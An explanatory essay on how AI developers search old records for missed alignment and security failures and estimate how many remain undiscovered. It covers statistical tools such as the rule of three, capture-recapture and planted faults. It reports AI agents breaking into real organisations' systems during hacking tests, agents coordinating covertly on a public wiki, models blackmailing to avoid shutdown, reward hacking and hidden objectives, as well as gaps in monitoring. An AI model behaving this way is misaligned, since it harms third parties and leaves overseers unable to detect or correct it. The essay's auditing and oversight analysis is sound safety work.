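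The team can test whether a repair generalizes by holding back some of the faults it has found. If it knows of ten kinds of shortcut, it can train against seven and keep three for testing. Suppose the model took each kind 40% of the time before training. If the rate falls to 2% for the seven and 5% for the other three, the repair has probably taught something general. If the other three stay at 35%, the team has fixed only the seven it trained against. Once it trains against those three as well, it needs new kinds of shortcut to test with.

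Earlier research had shown that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried several kinds of training to correct this in older Claude models, as described in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so anyone who looked only at the test would have concluded that the training had worked.

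Training that looked much less like the test generalised better. In one experiment, training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the AI itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. One explanation is that reasons apply to more situations than examples do.

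A score near zero on a well-known test is somewhat suspect because the model may recognise the scenario, so the separate audits are better evidence. But Anthropic was auditing its own models, and audits also become less reliable as developers use their results to choose between training methods.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of rules for behaviour before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on which rules they had read about first. Examples alone therefore don't determine what a model learns, so a repair that uses only examples might not teach the intended values. If the rules themselves contain an error, this kind of training could spread it just as widely.

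If the grader is at fault, developers should fix it first, because penalising the finished model leaves the faulty reward in place for the next training run. If they know when the hacking began, they can resume training with the corrected grader from a copy of the model saved before that point. Afterwards, they need a hidden test that wasn't used to find the fault.

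## Searching old records and estimating what remains undiscovered

After a team repairs a fault, it still needs to know how often the fault has already caused harm. An assumption that failed once may well have failed before, when nobody was checking. In a retrospective search, the team goes through stored records to find those earlier failures.

The choice of records can decide the result, so the team needs records that stay accurate when the assumption is false. At the site whose firefighting alarm measured only pressure, staff who found one closed valve would want to know how often the site had been without water before. The alarm's log wouldn't help, because the alarm hadn't sounded. Maintenance records might help, since they could list each time someone shut a valve to work on the pipe.

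### Anthropic's search for tests that reached the internet

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude entered the systems of real organisations.

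Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had noticed that the environments were connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat in Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That was a fair description in July, when Anthropic started looking only because another company had reported a failure. By the end of August, Anthropic had added a program that detects unexpected internet access as it happens, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

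In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. The longest time an incident had gone undetected was therefore about seven months, not three.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs, and staff found an incident when they scanned them. So the weak point was the list of runs to examine. Anthropic had built that list from its beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, but it was searching because some of those beliefs were wrong.

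### What the larger search could miss

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with others from many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and agents working under other agents. A program first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

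An incident could have escaped this search in several ways.

- The transcript may not have been in the collection, which included only some of the tests unrelated to hacking, or nobody may have saved it.
- The address scan could miss a run in which a program reached the internet without leaving an address in the transcript. It would also pass over harm that did not involve the internet.
- Claude could read a transcript and misjudge it, as Anthropic's monitor did with the Mythos 5 incident.
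- Staff could judge a real incident to be less severe than the four, which would leave it outside the published result.

At least one known case escaped in one of these ways. Anthropic did not detect Claude's false murder tip of 18 July until late September, after it had published the results of the larger search on 9 September. The transcript may have been missing, Claude may have reviewed it without flagging it, or staff may have thought it less serious than a break-in. Anthropic's published results fit all three explanations, because the company reported only that it had found nothing else as bad as the four.

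Finding the four incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but not much. Suppose the search detects each incident with probability s. The probability of detecting all four is s⁴, and

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

A search that misses about half of all incidents would still find all four known incidents about one time in 20. Anthropic's staff also designed the search knowing what those four looked like, so finding them is an easier test than finding an incident nobody has seen.

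### Filters that kept no log

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a larger gap, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

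A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filter's blocking and its logging. Anyone who checked the log for signs of misuse would have found none and could have taken that as good news, even though any misuse would have gone unrecorded.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to find weaknesses. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

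The sampling was thinnest for red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30 of about 378. A malicious contractor would have had the best cover there, because red-teamers are expected to ask questions such as how to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. The short conversations are reasonable evidence about the typical contractor, but much weaker evidence about one person who took the job to misuse the model.

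The company also corrected its previous risk report, which it had published in February while the filters were still off. That report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company had rated the risk from its models as "very low" and now thinks it was "low".

Anthropic concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It may seem odd that finding and closing a gap should make a company expect more of them, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose managers think it equally likely that their way of working leaves an average of one hidden gap or an average of five. They expect three. Then somebody stumbles on a gap, which is about five times as likely if there are usually five. The odds are now five to one in favour of the worse possibility, and if gaps arise independently, the expected number still hidden is

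(5 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 6 ≈ 4.3

The company has closed one gap and should expect more of them than before.

A second failure on the same platforms supports this inference. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used for models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which was available through this route for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the outsider's warning.

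### Posts on a German wiki

Outsiders can sometimes search records that a company does not control. On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers with each other.

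A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. But the wiki keeps every earlier version of a page, so the researchers could rebuild the deleted posts from its edit history. Neither the agents nor the moderator could easily remove that history. By contrast, OpenAI had wiped its agents' internal message board in July.

The evidence linking the posts to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud computing service. Visitors from OpenAI's network looked at the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and shut it down. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident, but did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the activity.

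OpenAI said it had treated the posts as a research matter instead of a security incident. If the company had searched its security records in July for earlier cases of agents communicating, it might well have missed the wiki. A search for failures of the assumption that agents cannot reach each other would also have to cover research notes, training logs and complaints from outsiders.

The researchers' search was incomplete too. By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported 12 more websites that the agents had apparently reached, and a day later Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding new ones. Willison, a programmer who made the published data searchable in a database, saw hints that many other wikis were affected. His timeline starts with test edits on another wiki on 11 May, a day before the first note in OpenAI's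 account of its agents' behaviour.

These searches are more likely to find activity on sites that anyone can read and that keep their history, and to find agents that revealed what they were. Nolan reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Someone who searched the web for such names would miss the other half, and would find nothing on a site where all the agents chose plainer names.

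### What a sample without faults can prove

A team can try to estimate how many faults a search missed. The easiest method is to read a random sample of the records that the search passed over. The frequency of faults in the sample gives an estimate for the rest. If the sample contains no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit on that frequency.

Let p be the share of records that contain a fault. The probability that n random records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean sample only 5% likely:

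(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a team reads 300 random records and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the records contain a fault. The 1% is 3 divided by 300, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

For Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, the limit is 3/30, or 10%. Even if the staff who read those 30 would have recognised any misuse, as many as 38 of the 378 transcripts could have contained some. Anthropic could have replaced this estimate with a count by reading the remaining 348, which would take a small team a few days.

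The rule is much less useful for rare faults in a large archive. Anthropic's address scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If staff read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, the upper limit on the incident rate would be one in 1,000, or about 472,000 incidents across the set. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read about 120 million transcripts. Random reading can show that a fault is not common, but a team looking for a handful of break-ins needs a targeted search and another way to measure how much that search misses.

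The rule also assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only a share d, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If readers notice only half the faults, the limit doubles, so 300 clean records rule out only rates above 2%. If readers cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, d is zero for that kind, and even a large sample sets no limit on its rate. This may happen when a reader shares the designers' false assumption. The pilots United tested on the ground all read the Dulles chart correctly, and testing several hundred more could have given the same reassuring result.

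### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same document.

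Suppose two teams search an archive independently. Team A finds 40 incidents and team B finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 20 of team B's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all incidents, the total is

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different incidents, so about ten remain unseen. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70, even if chance is the only source of error.

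The calculation depends on independence, meaning that an incident found by team A is no more likely than any other to be found by team B. This is seldom true, because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose an archive contains 100 incidents, and that each team has a 90% chance of finding any of 30 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of 70 obscure ones. On average, each team finds

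0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34

and the number on both lists is

0.81 × 30 + 0.01 × 70 = 25

The estimate is then 34 × 34 / 25, or about 46. The teams have found 43 different incidents between them, so they believe only three remain, when 57 do. They made no mistake in their searching or their arithmetic. The overlap is large because both teams found the same obvious cases, not because they found nearly all the incidents.

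If there were 40 more incidents of a kind that neither team could find, the estimate would not change, because neither list would include them. The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the archive between them, few incidents will be on both lists. But people who work for one company and share its tools usually find and miss the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low. In 2000, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method against real software inspections. With too few inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

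Anthropic's two searches show how misleading the formula can be. The July search found three incidents, and the larger one found those three and one more. The formula gives (3 × 4) / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain undiscovered. But the staff who ran the larger search already knew about all four, so finding them again did not show how many incidents either search had missed. The two searches also covered different sets of records, and both relied on AI to search them.

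A better comparison would use different kinds of records. One team could search transcripts while another, without seeing the first team's results, searched network logs for connections that should have been impossible. Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead someone reading its transcript about whether a system was real, but it would not alter a log of where the data went. OpenAI could also compare its own list of websites its agents reached with the list compiled by outsiders. If the outsiders had found many sites that OpenAI did not know about, the company should expect that many more remain undiscovered.

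### Planting faults to test the searchers

A team can also measure a search by hiding faults in the records and counting how many the searchers find. The computer scientist Harlan Mills suggested this for software in the 1970s. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have probably found about 75% of the real ones too. If they have also found 30 real faults, the estimated total is

30 / 0.75 = 40

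which leaves ten undiscovered. Anthropic could have added 100 invented incidents to its 481 million transcripts without telling the people who designed the search. If the search had found 80 of them, the four real incidents would suggest a total of about five.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a model itself by training it to do whatever it believed the graders used in training would reward, even when the graders were wrong. For example, the model had read that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

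Three of the four teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, which is all that most outsiders can do. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since three out of four is compatible with any true rate from about 20% to 99%. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas people who review a model before release may reasonably expect to find nothing.

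Later work measured automated auditors, which can repeat a search many times. Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2025 that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and the models avoid admitting to their behaviour when asked. Auditors did better on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than from examples, so the measured success rate depends on how the researchers planted the fault.

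Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which can come from a mistaken grader or an accident in training. People can plant only the kinds of faults they can imagine, and these are often the kinds they already know how to look for. Before July, a test of Anthropic's search tools would probably not have included a run from a supposedly sealed environment that was connected to the internet, because nobody had thought of that fault. A search could then find 95% of the planted faults but miss all the real faults of a kind nobody had imagined. Teams can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to design the faults and by planting copies of real incidents from other companies.

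### What a company can claim after a clean search

When a search finds no more faults, that result applies only to the records searched, the kind of fault sought and the method used. Anthropic can claim that it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the transcripts that showed them, and found four serious incidents. It could strengthen that claim by publishing how many planted incidents the same search finds. It cannot yet claim that there were only four, because nobody knows how often the search misses one.

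Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the broader claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, partly because "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". A model with this fault would be badly misaligned across most situations without the company knowing. Anthropic offers four arguments for this rating, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. It rates the fault "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

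These four moderate arguments overlap, so together they are weaker than four independent ones could be. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the assessment of the current models depends on much the same ability. If the company's methods cannot detect some kind of severe misalignment, both arguments fail.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They agree mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a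 higher risk.

When a search finds little but cannot rule out a fault, an inspector can sensibly ask how much harm the fault could do. If the model has limited abilities, the harm may be small. But the developer can no longer rely on this once it trains a more capable model, and it will then need much better evidence about the fault itself.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic had also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal records. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete removal of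 one incident, which it described as among the most informative about alignment.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
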